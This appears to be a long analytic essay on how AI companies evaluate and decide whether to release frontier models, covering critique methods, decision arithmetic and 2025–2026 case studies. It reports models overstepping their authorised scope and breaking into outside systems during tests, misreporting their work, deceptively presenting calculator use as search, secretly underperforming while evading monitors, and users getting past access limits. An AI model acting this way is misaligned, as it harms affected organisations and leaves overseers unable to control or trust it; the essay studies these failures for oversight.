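It would have added little on the night before the Challenger launch, when the engineers had already described how the seals might fail. It could have helped earlier, when Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, had come to believe the company should ship no more boosters until it fixed the seals. When the Presidential Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Writing the concern down in a meeting with his managers would have put it in front of them.

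### Assigned critics and real ones

A devil's advocate is someone whose job is to argue against the group's preferred option, whether or not they believe the argument. Usually the group presents its plan and the reasons for it, the advocate attacks the assumptions, and the group revises the plan or answers the criticism. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that this process led to better decisions than following an expert's recommendation with no criticism.

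Someone who really disagrees with a draft conclusion seems to challenge it better than someone assigned to argue against it. In a 2001 experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups with a genuine dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with a devil's advocate, even when the group knew that the advocate believed their own argument. In a related study, people who heard a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for what they already believed, perhaps because they felt they had considered the other side.

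In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey tested whether disagreement makes groups less likely to look mainly for information that supports the option they already favour. They put 201 employees and managers in groups of three to make a business decision. In some groups everyone started with the same preference, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement reduced the bias more than the devil's advocate did.

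These were short experiments with strangers, and a dissenter who has to keep working with the group may hold back. But the results suggest a company should find out who disagrees before it appoints a critic. Five of the staff Anthropic surveyed about Opus 4.6 were possible dissenters. As well as checking their answers, Anthropic could have asked them to write the strongest case that they were right. The stress-testing team could then have judged that case alongside the draft.

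If nobody disagrees, an assigned critic is still better than none. The company should also collect everyone's opinion before the discussion starts, as the IDEA protocol does. Having each person write theirs on a slip of paper would be enough. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly he was surprised that groups don't do this more often.

### Comparing explanations

A group may also stop too early because it has considered only one explanation of the evidence. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to prevent this. An analyst using the method lists all the reasonable explanations and the evidence, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then concentrates on the evidence against each explanation and favours the one with the least.

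This invented example applies the method to a model that did badly on a hacking test.

| Evidence | The model lacks the ability | The scaffold is too weak | The model is failing on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| It got a low score | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| It got the same score with a much better scaffold | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Its transcripts show long, serious attempts | Consistent | Consistent | Somewhat inconsistent |

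The low score is the most obvious evidence, but it fits every explanation, so it can't help the evaluator choose between them. The new scaffold and the transcripts are more informative. The method would therefore be a good way to decide which test to run next.

Intelligence agencies taught the method for years before anyone tested it properly, and the results have been disappointing. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues gave 24 people a complex case to analyse. The method reduced their tendency to favour evidence for their first theory, but only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or to work as they liked. The analysts trained in the method skipped some steps. The study found mixed evidence that the method reduced bias, and some evidence that it made judgments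 less consistent and less accurate.

Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami (2018) measured accuracy more directly, apparently with the same group of analysts, who judged probabilities from evidence whose reliability they knew. Analysts using the method were better at recognising useful information, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts working without it. A simple calculation helped far more, cutting the mean error by 61%. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts.

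This may be because such a table leaves out how likely each explanation was to begin with and how strongly each piece of evidence counts against it. Evaluators could use the table to choose their next test, but should estimate probabilities separately and combine several people's estimates.

### Short of time

All these methods take time, and AI evaluators have often had little of it. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its model GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May. Staff received invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers now had only days,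 compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. But automation can't speed up a trial in which people spend weeks in a laboratory. A shorter test is not always a worse one, and both articles relied largely on unnamed people.

Outside evaluators had similar deadlines. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With less than three weeks, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

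A longer period can help, but it can also delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model, so the evaluators end up testing a version that the public never gets.

Time pressure also led Anthropic staff to use Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the tests it was undergoing and analyse the results. If the model had hidden aims, it could have tampered with the evidence about itself. Anthropic thought this risk was insignificant because it considered its training methods unlikely to produce such aims and had found no sign of them in Opus 4.6. Finding no sign is weaker evidence if the model helped with the tests for hidden aims. Anthropic's disclosure does not identify the tests involved.

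Anthropic also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept changes to their code that they don't fully understand. Even with a harmless model, an ordinary bug could lower a score and make the model look safe. A team could reduce both risks by having an older model do the repairs, or by rerunning a few tests with code that a person has checked line by line.

By late 2026, the largest companies said that safety work sometimes slowed them down. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were delaying its releases, and Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models. Outside reviewers still had to work quickly. METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, which was more than the week evaluators had in 2025 but only half of what the European code recommends.

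### Who the critics answer to

A critic with enough time still needs to be free to object. Anthropic's stress-testing team is separate from the teams whose report it criticises, but all of them work for the chief executive who makes the final decision. Thiokol's engineers were in much the same position. Thiokol also depended on NASA for its contract, so even its own objection as a company was hard to maintain.

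Internal critics can see confidential results, talk to the people who ran the tests, and raise a problem while there is still time to fix it. A company could make them more independent by letting them take an unresolved objection to its board and publishing the objection alongside the decision. The executives would still decide, but they could no longer keep a serious disagreement to themselves, as managers did before the Challenger launch.

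Outside reviewers depend on the company in other ways. METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. It did neither, although METR criticised the staff survey on which the report's argument depended. If Anthropic had removed anything, METR could have said so. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that the review was taking place, which weakened the veto in practice because people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared.

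But a veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may soften a criticism, and readers can't see what the reviewer left out. METR describes the arrangement as a pilot and wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

The timing limited the review more than the veto did. METR received the supporting material on 6 March, about a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and sent its finished review on 27 April. The review could lead Anthropic to correct its report and improve its next survey, but it came too late to affect the release.

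Reviewers also depend on what the company lets them examine. Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers, though they may also get versions without safeguards. With grey-box access, they can see some of the model's inner workings and train it further on their own data. White-box access covers the whole model, which makes it easier to find abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal.

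Companies worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk, for example by keeping the model on their own servers while evaluators work on it. They also want evaluators to get more information, such as how the company ran its own tests.

### The 14-day wait and the auditors

Two recent commitments could give critics more time and more independence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make AI more capable. He called the wait an experiment. Without it, a model could start helping to build its successor before anyone had thoroughly tested the model itself, and researchers who had come to rely on it would be reluctant to stop using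 it.

The wait gives evaluators two weeks in which nobody is using the model for that work. That is enough time to run automated tests, hold a premortem and read a good number of transcripts, but not to run a long uplift trial. It is only about half of the 20 business days in the European code. The wait will make little difference unless evaluators spend it looking for problems and someone is willing to extend it if they find any.

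The other commitment is to hire outside auditors. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do so by 31 December and to set up internal safety teams. The commitment is voluntary and comes from an accord the companies signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the companies may hire auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

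An auditor can check whether a company did what it said it would do, such as whether the internal critics saw the final report, whether anyone changed a limit after seeing the results, and whether an open problem had disappeared from the records. An auditor at NASA might have noticed that staff had marked the seal problem as closed when nobody had fixed it. But the Presidential Commission found that NASA had followed its review process for Challenger, so an auditor who checked only the procedure could have approved the launch.

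## Choosing between release, restriction, delay and refusal

Two executives can agree that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and still disagree about whether to release it. Releasing a dangerous model could cause enormous harm, but withholding a safe one deprives people of a useful tool and the company of sales. An executive who worries more about the harm may hold a model back on evidence that would satisfy a colleague.

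### The cost of each mistake

Suppose releasing a model to everyone brings 30 units of benefit but also causes 1,000 units of harm if the model is dangerous. If the chance of danger is 5%, the expected harm is 50 units, so the expected value of release is 30 − 50 = −20 units.

The company could instead restrict the model with filters and limits on who may use it. Suppose this keeps 60% of the benefit and removes 90% of the harm. The benefit falls to 18 units and the expected harm to 5, so restriction is worth 13. Refusing to release the model is worth 0. Restriction is therefore the best of the three options, even though the model is probably safe.

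If the chance of danger is p, release is worth 30 − 1,000p and restriction is worth 18 − 100p. Release is best when p is below about 1.3%, restriction is best between about 1.3% and 18%, and refusal is best above 18%. So evaluators who disagree about whether the chance is 2% or 15% can still agree to restrict the model.

People who put a different value on the harm will choose differently. Someone who puts it at 200 units would release the model, because release would be worth 20 and restriction 17. At 5,000 units, even restriction would be worth −7, so they would refuse. A company that expects to bear only a fifth of the harm has a reason to use the lower figure, which is a good argument for giving outsiders a say in how much the harm should count.

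The company could also delay its decision and run another test. Suppose the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The test flags 40 of the dangerous models and 95 of the safe ones. The other 865 pass, including 10 dangerous ones.

A model that passes the test has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, which is just low enough for a full release. A model that the test flags has about a 30% chance, which is high enough for refusal. By releasing the 865 models that pass, the company would gain 25,950 units of benefit and cause 10,000 units of harm. The net benefit is about 16 units for each of the 1,000 models, compared with 13 for restricting them all immediately. Waiting for the test is therefore better only if the delay reduces the net benefit by less than about 3 units per model.

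A company can sometimes avoid this trade-off by releasing a restricted version while it keeps testing. This provides some of the benefit of release, but the company accepts some risk before the results are in.

### Accuracy and caution

An evaluator who rejects many models may be good at spotting danger, or may just be quick to reject. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the 1950s, treats accuracy and caution separately. A radar operator's accuracy is how well they can tell an aircraft from noise, and their caution is how faint a signal they will still report.

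A company can lower the score at which the test in the example flags a model. The test would then catch more dangerous models but also wrongly flag more safe ones. The table shows three cut-offs for this test, assuming that the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of the same width.

| Cut-off | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Best choice after a pass | Best choice after a flag | Longest delay worth accepting (units) |
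|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95% | 32% | Release | Restrict | 5.5 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | Release | Refuse | 3 |
| Lenient | 50% | 2% | Restrict | Refuse | 1.7 |

The test is equally accurate in all three rows, but it is worth almost twice as much with the cautious cut-off as with the middle one, because missing a dangerous model is so much worse than flagging a safe one. If missing a dangerous model caused only 200 units of harm, the middle cut-off would be best.

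The cut-off also changes how likely a flagged model is to be dangerous. The chance is more than 50% under the lenient cut-off but only about 14% under the cautious one, so a company using the cautious cut-off should restrict flagged models instead of automatically refusing to release them.

If a company keeps delaying models that turn out to be safe, it could loosen its cut-off or build a better test. Loosening the cut-off is quick, but it increases the number of dangerous models released. A better test can reduce both unnecessary delays and dangerous releases.

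### When the inputs are guesses

In a real decision, every number in the example would be an estimate. The table changes one number at a time and holds the rest fixed.

| Change to the example | Release | Restriction | Refusal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | 13 | 0 | Restrict |
| The chance of danger is 1% | 20 | 17 | 0 | Release |
| The chance of danger is 20% | −170 | −2 | 0 | Refuse |
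| Restriction removes only half the harm | −20 | −7 | 0 | Refuse |
| An older model already provides 25 of the 30 units of benefit | −45 | −2 | 0 | Refuse |

Uncertainty about the safeguards matters as much as uncertainty about the model. Restriction is better than refusal only if it removes at least 64% of the harm, and nobody can measure how much it removes until attackers have had time to test the safeguards.

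Suppose two equally trusted evaluators put the chance of danger at 1% and 20%. The first would release the model and the second would refuse. At their average of 10.5%, restriction is the best choice and is worth 7.5 units. If the company could find out which evaluator was right, it would release the model half the time, for 20 units, and refuse the other half, for 0 units, which averages 10. Settling the disagreement is therefore worth 2.5 units. A company that looks only at the average would miss this reason to keep investigating.

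The calculation can show which numbers the answer depends on, even when those numbers are too unreliable to give a reliable answer. If a company would restrict the model at both the lowest and highest chances of danger its evaluators find plausible, a more precise estimate wouldn't change that decision, so the company should spend its remaining time testing the safeguards.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

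Anthropic and OpenAI have explained their most cautious decisions in words, without publishing a calculation like this one. The table compares five of them.

| Model | Evidence | Default under the company's rules | Choice | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out the lower weapons threshold | Stronger safeguards unless the model is far enough below the threshold | Release with stronger safeguards | Precaution |
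| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Large increase in hacking ability | No rule against general release | Access for selected partners | Danger of misuse, and value to defenders |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking ability at least as high as Mythos Preview's | Strong safeguards against help with known weapons | General release with filters | Filters allow a quick and safe release |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out its "Critical" cyber level, then found that the model had reached it | No release until safeguards reduce the risk enough | Slower development, then a phased release | Safeguards are now sufficient |
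| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse than its predecessor at staying within its task and reporting its work | A "bar" that OpenAI's statement did not define | No release | The model did not meet the bar |

OpenAI released a model that it believed could attack well-protected systems, but shelved another whose reported problems were about honesty and obedience. The companies' decisions did not simply become stricter as the evidence of danger grew.

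Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not found that the model had done so. In one Anthropic trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as with only the internet. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day with ordinary safeguards because it could still rule out the threshold for that model.

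Adding safeguards because of doubt makes sense when they barely reduce the model's usefulness. Anthropic aimed the extra filters for Opus 4 at a narrow range of weapons questions, which most users never ask. In the invented example, a filter that kept 99% of the benefit and removed half the harm would be better than full release whenever the chance of danger was above 0.06%.

"Cannot rule out" is too vague to settle the choice between restriction and refusal. An evaluator could use the phrase for a 2% or a 60% chance of danger, which can call for different decisions. The phrase also becomes less informative as tests saturate, because evaluators will eventually be unable to rule out anything for any new model. Anthropic may already have found this with Opus 4.6, when it turned to its staff's opinions instead of treating the model as having crossed the research threshold.

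### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive use. This was more cautious than Anthropic's safety policy required, so the company could also have reversed the decision without breaking the policy.

According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), members of a Discord group reached the model despite the limits on access, by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming conventions and using a contractor's access. In June, Anthropic widened the programme to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each new organisation can use the model to fix its own software but also gives outsiders another possible way in.

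Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public the same month. The underlying model was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, but the company now had filters that switched to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions, so most people could use nearly all of the new model's abilities.

If a filter like this kept 95% of the benefit in the invented example and removed 90% of the harm, it would be worth 23.5 units, compared with 13 for the original restriction. But the number of sessions is only a rough guide to the benefit, because a security researcher whose requests nearly all went to the weaker model would have gained almost nothing from Fable 5.

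Anthropic also misjudged one of the drawbacks. At first it quietly altered the model's answers to some requests about building frontier AI models, about 0.03% of queries. Many users, including people whose requests would never have triggered the safeguard, objected because nobody could tell whether an answer had been altered. Within 48 hours Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to the weaker model. This makes the filter easier to evade, since attackers can see when they have triggered it, but it also lets honest users know which model they are getting.

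### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

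OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored its actions, and paused any internal work with it that did not yet meet the new security standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

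OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the company's latest models. The pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It is hard to tell how much Astra's test results alone would have slowed OpenAI down.

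By 1 September, the evidence that Astra was dangerous had become stronger. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so the company wrote a new test using 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model until then, and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system.

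OpenAI released the model two days later. The company was more certain of the danger than it had been in August, but it now believed that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Releasing on that basis relies much more on the safeguards. If danger were certain in the invented example, restriction would have to remove more than 98% of the harm to be better than refusal.

The published evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards are that good. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, including classifiers and stricter limits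 for suspicious accounts. A serious attack would also take much more than one forbidden answer.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get it first and paying customers within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. The release was closer to that of Fable 5 than to the restricted release of Mythos, because OpenAI gave the public most of the model and withheld one kind of ability. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared it with the Mythos release. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defending software.

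### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version in October as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, in two safety evaluations, the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at telling users accurately what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model had used other companies' tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission.

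The faults may have been closely related to the improvement OpenAI was trying to sell. The company expected GPT-6.1 to need less human supervision, and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. A persistent model is more useful because it can find another way to do a job when it meets an obstacle, but this also makes it more dangerous, since it may get around limits on what it is allowed to do.

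In the news reports, Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, describes the decision as a refusal, while Beaumont describes it as a delay. Gangwar points out that OpenAI could still release the model later. OpenAI refused to release one version, but for customers the effect was more like a delay. The company published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, so customers waited about seven weeks for a successor.

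OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and when testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI released it anyway, so the company does not refuse every model that is less safe in some respect than the one before it. OpenAI considers a model's own alignment the main protection and monitoring an extra layer, which may be why worse alignment scores stopped the release of GPT-6.1 when worse monitoring scores had not stopped GPT-6.

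Jain's remark about a bar suggests a fixed standard, which a model would pass or fail regardless of its predecessor's score. But the reasons she gave were comparisons with the previous model, and the reports do not include any scores. OpenAI's standard seems to have changed. In August the company announced that it now required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. In one test without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If GPT-6.1 had done so 10% of the time, it would have looked much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and much worse than GPT-6 Astra.

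OpenAI also had a good substitute to sell. GPT-6 Astra was already available, and Gangwar notes that OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before. In the invented example, if an older model already provides 25 of the 30 units of benefit, the best choice changes from restriction to refusal. Acting on the same fault would have meant giving up much more benefit if customers had badly needed the model.

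Restriction would probably have worked less well for GPT-6.1 than for GPT-6. A company can reduce the danger of hacking by limiting who gets help with it, but a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did will do so for honest users too. Closer monitoring could catch some of this, but customers would lose much of the benefit of a model that was supposed to need less supervision.

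The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had raised its standard to roughly the level of its last model and would lose little by enforcing it, because it had a substitute. This is an inference from the timing and OpenAI's public statements, because nobody outside the company has described the discussion. A better test would be a model that fails the standard when OpenAI has nothing similar to sell.

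Using the last model as the standard has some weaknesses. If the company should never have released that model, an equally safe new one is unacceptable too. And when a company compares two equally safe models on twenty tests, the newer one will do worse on about ten by chance, so someone must decide how much worse is too much, and on which tests.

### Is the caution marketing?

Some critics think companies talk about danger to make their models sound impressive. OpenAI has a commercial reason to do so. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of AI for cyber defense as a critical revenue stream. Telling security teams that a model is too dangerous for the public also tells them it is powerful, and limited access may make them want it more.

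Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, is sceptical for another reason. OpenAI was short of computing power in September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary pause with rival companies. It had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to serve existing ones. A company short of computing power loses less by delaying a new model, so its caution is weaker evidence of how seriously it takes the risk.

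The best reply is that OpenAI committed resources to some of its caution. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* argues that a company would not use this much computing power on a problem it thought it had solved. The article overstates the figure by calling it a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, since the company does not monitor everything it runs. The amount is still large, and especially inconvenient to give up when computing power is scarce.

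OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 is also hard to explain as advertising. The company dropped the model a day before its annual developer conference and told reporters that it was more deceptive than the previous model, which would appeal to few customers.

A company's warning can be correct even if the company profits from it, so outsiders should give the most weight to claims that somebody else can check. Astra had exploited two unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers of the affected software. The maintainers can confirm whether the flaws are real, but nobody outside the company can confirm a statement that a model failed to meet the required standard.

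### Is the caution too weak?

Other critics believe the danger is real and that OpenAI should have done more before releasing GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to broad claims about alignment that rest on tests of everyday use. In one OpenAI test of more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper argues that such tasks may never give the model a good reason to misbehave, so they can't show what it would do if it had one.

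OpenAI also ran tests that tempted Astra to break into forbidden systems, and Astra never tried to. This partly answers the objection, but a perfect score doesn't prove that the model never would. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have had about a 5% chance of passing them all.

The monitoring results make good scores harder to trust. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety-related tasks it didn't like.

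OpenAI replies that the worrying results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that Astra can do this but not that it is inclined to. The distinction is fair, and Astra did better than its predecessor on the alignment tests. But OpenAI relies on the alignment results to show that the model is unlikely to evade its monitors, and a model that could hide its abilities might also be able to hide its aims. When monitoring becomes weaker, a company should require stronger evidence of alignment before release. OpenAI has not explained how much stronger its evidence for Astra had to be.

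OpenAI also judges its own safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* allows its leadership to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, although a board committee oversees the decision. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves room for very different decisions about the same model. One executive might accept safeguards that remove 90% of the harm, while another might insist on 99%.

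Both groups of critics could be right, because a company can exaggerate a danger in its publicity and still do too little about it. Publishing GPT-6.1's scores beside those of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 would help answer both. Outsiders could then see how badly the shelved model did, and whether its successor fixed the problem or OpenAI lowered its standard for release.

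## Learning from what happens after the decision

After a release, the company starts to find out whether its evaluators were right. Users look for ways around the filters, monitoring software flags misbehaviour, and customers build scaffolds that nobody tested. Evaluators need this feedback to develop skilled intuition. To learn from it, they have to know what they expected beforehand, but people remember their predictions badly. Before Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, when students believed an outcome had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

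### Writing the prediction down

Evaluators can avoid this problem by writing a decision record before the release and not editing it later. Here is an invented example for a model with a new filter against hacking requests.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The filter will hold for 90 days after release |
| Probability | 85% |
| Evidence used | Specialists failed to get past it in two weeks; the last model's filter held for five months |
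| What would show it wrong | One method works on at least half of a fixed set of 50 forbidden requests |

The last entry stops the company from arguing afterwards that a successful attack doesn't count. If the filter fails in the first week, the evidence entry shows the evaluators that they relied on a two-week test, so they can give such tests less weight next time.

A well-calibrated evaluator will be wrong on 15% of the predictions it makes at 85%, so a single failure doesn't show that 85% was the wrong figure. The company has to score many predictions together. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

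Suppose an evaluator gives a 10% chance to each of ten possible safeguard failures, and three of them occur. Each failure that occurs adds 0.9², or 0.81, and each one that doesn't adds 0.1², or 0.01. The score is (3 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.25. The table compares this score with those of other forecasts for the same ten events.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10% for all ten | 0.25 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.25 |
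| 30% for all ten | 0.21 |
| 60% for the three that occurred, 10% for the rest | 0.055 |

The evaluator did no better than someone who answered 50% to every question. Answering 30% would have been better, but knowing which safeguards were weak would have helped far more.

Ten predictions are too few to judge anyone by. If each of ten safeguards had an independent 10% chance of failing, three or more would fail about 7% of the time. A single new attack method might also defeat three safeguards at once, and those failures would be closer to one mistake than three.

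### Forecasts that somebody checks

Weather forecasters show that frequent scoring can help people judge probabilities well. The US weather service has published probabilities of rain since 1965, and forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that the forecasters were very well calibrated. When they gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time.

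OpenAI has tried something similar with model behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, removed its last answer and had the new model write another. An automated grader counted how often the new answers contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their predictions before looking at the results, though they had updated their method after the model came out.

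The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be estimated as about 15 or 7.

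OpenAI's method did less well when compared with simply assuming that each behaviour would occur at the same rate as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the method's simulation was closer to the actual rate on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. Many of the rates had barely changed, which favoured the simple assumption. Eleven behaviours had changed in rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer on 8 of them.

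The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from unrealistic features of the simulation, such as its tools, rather than from changes in what users asked. Evaluators rarely get such a specific explanation of why a prediction failed.

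The method uses the same grader to produce both the prediction and the result. If the grader can't recognise some kind of deception, it will miss that deception both before and after the release, and the forecast will look accurate. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so the company still needs other tests for rare but severe failures.

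### Near misses

Airlines learn about rare disasters partly from near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines.

The US government started a system for reporting aviation mistakes in 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. NASA has received more than a million reports and uses them to warn about hazards. It is hard to say how many accidents this has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons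 over the same period. The reports also can't be used to measure how common a mistake is, since people choose whether to send them.

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests at several companies. These incidents affected real organisations but were far less severe than the catastrophes that safety policies describe. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it to them.

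That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left some out. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company released Opus 4.6 in February, so the transcript existed when its executives made the release decision, but apparently nobody had noticed the incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

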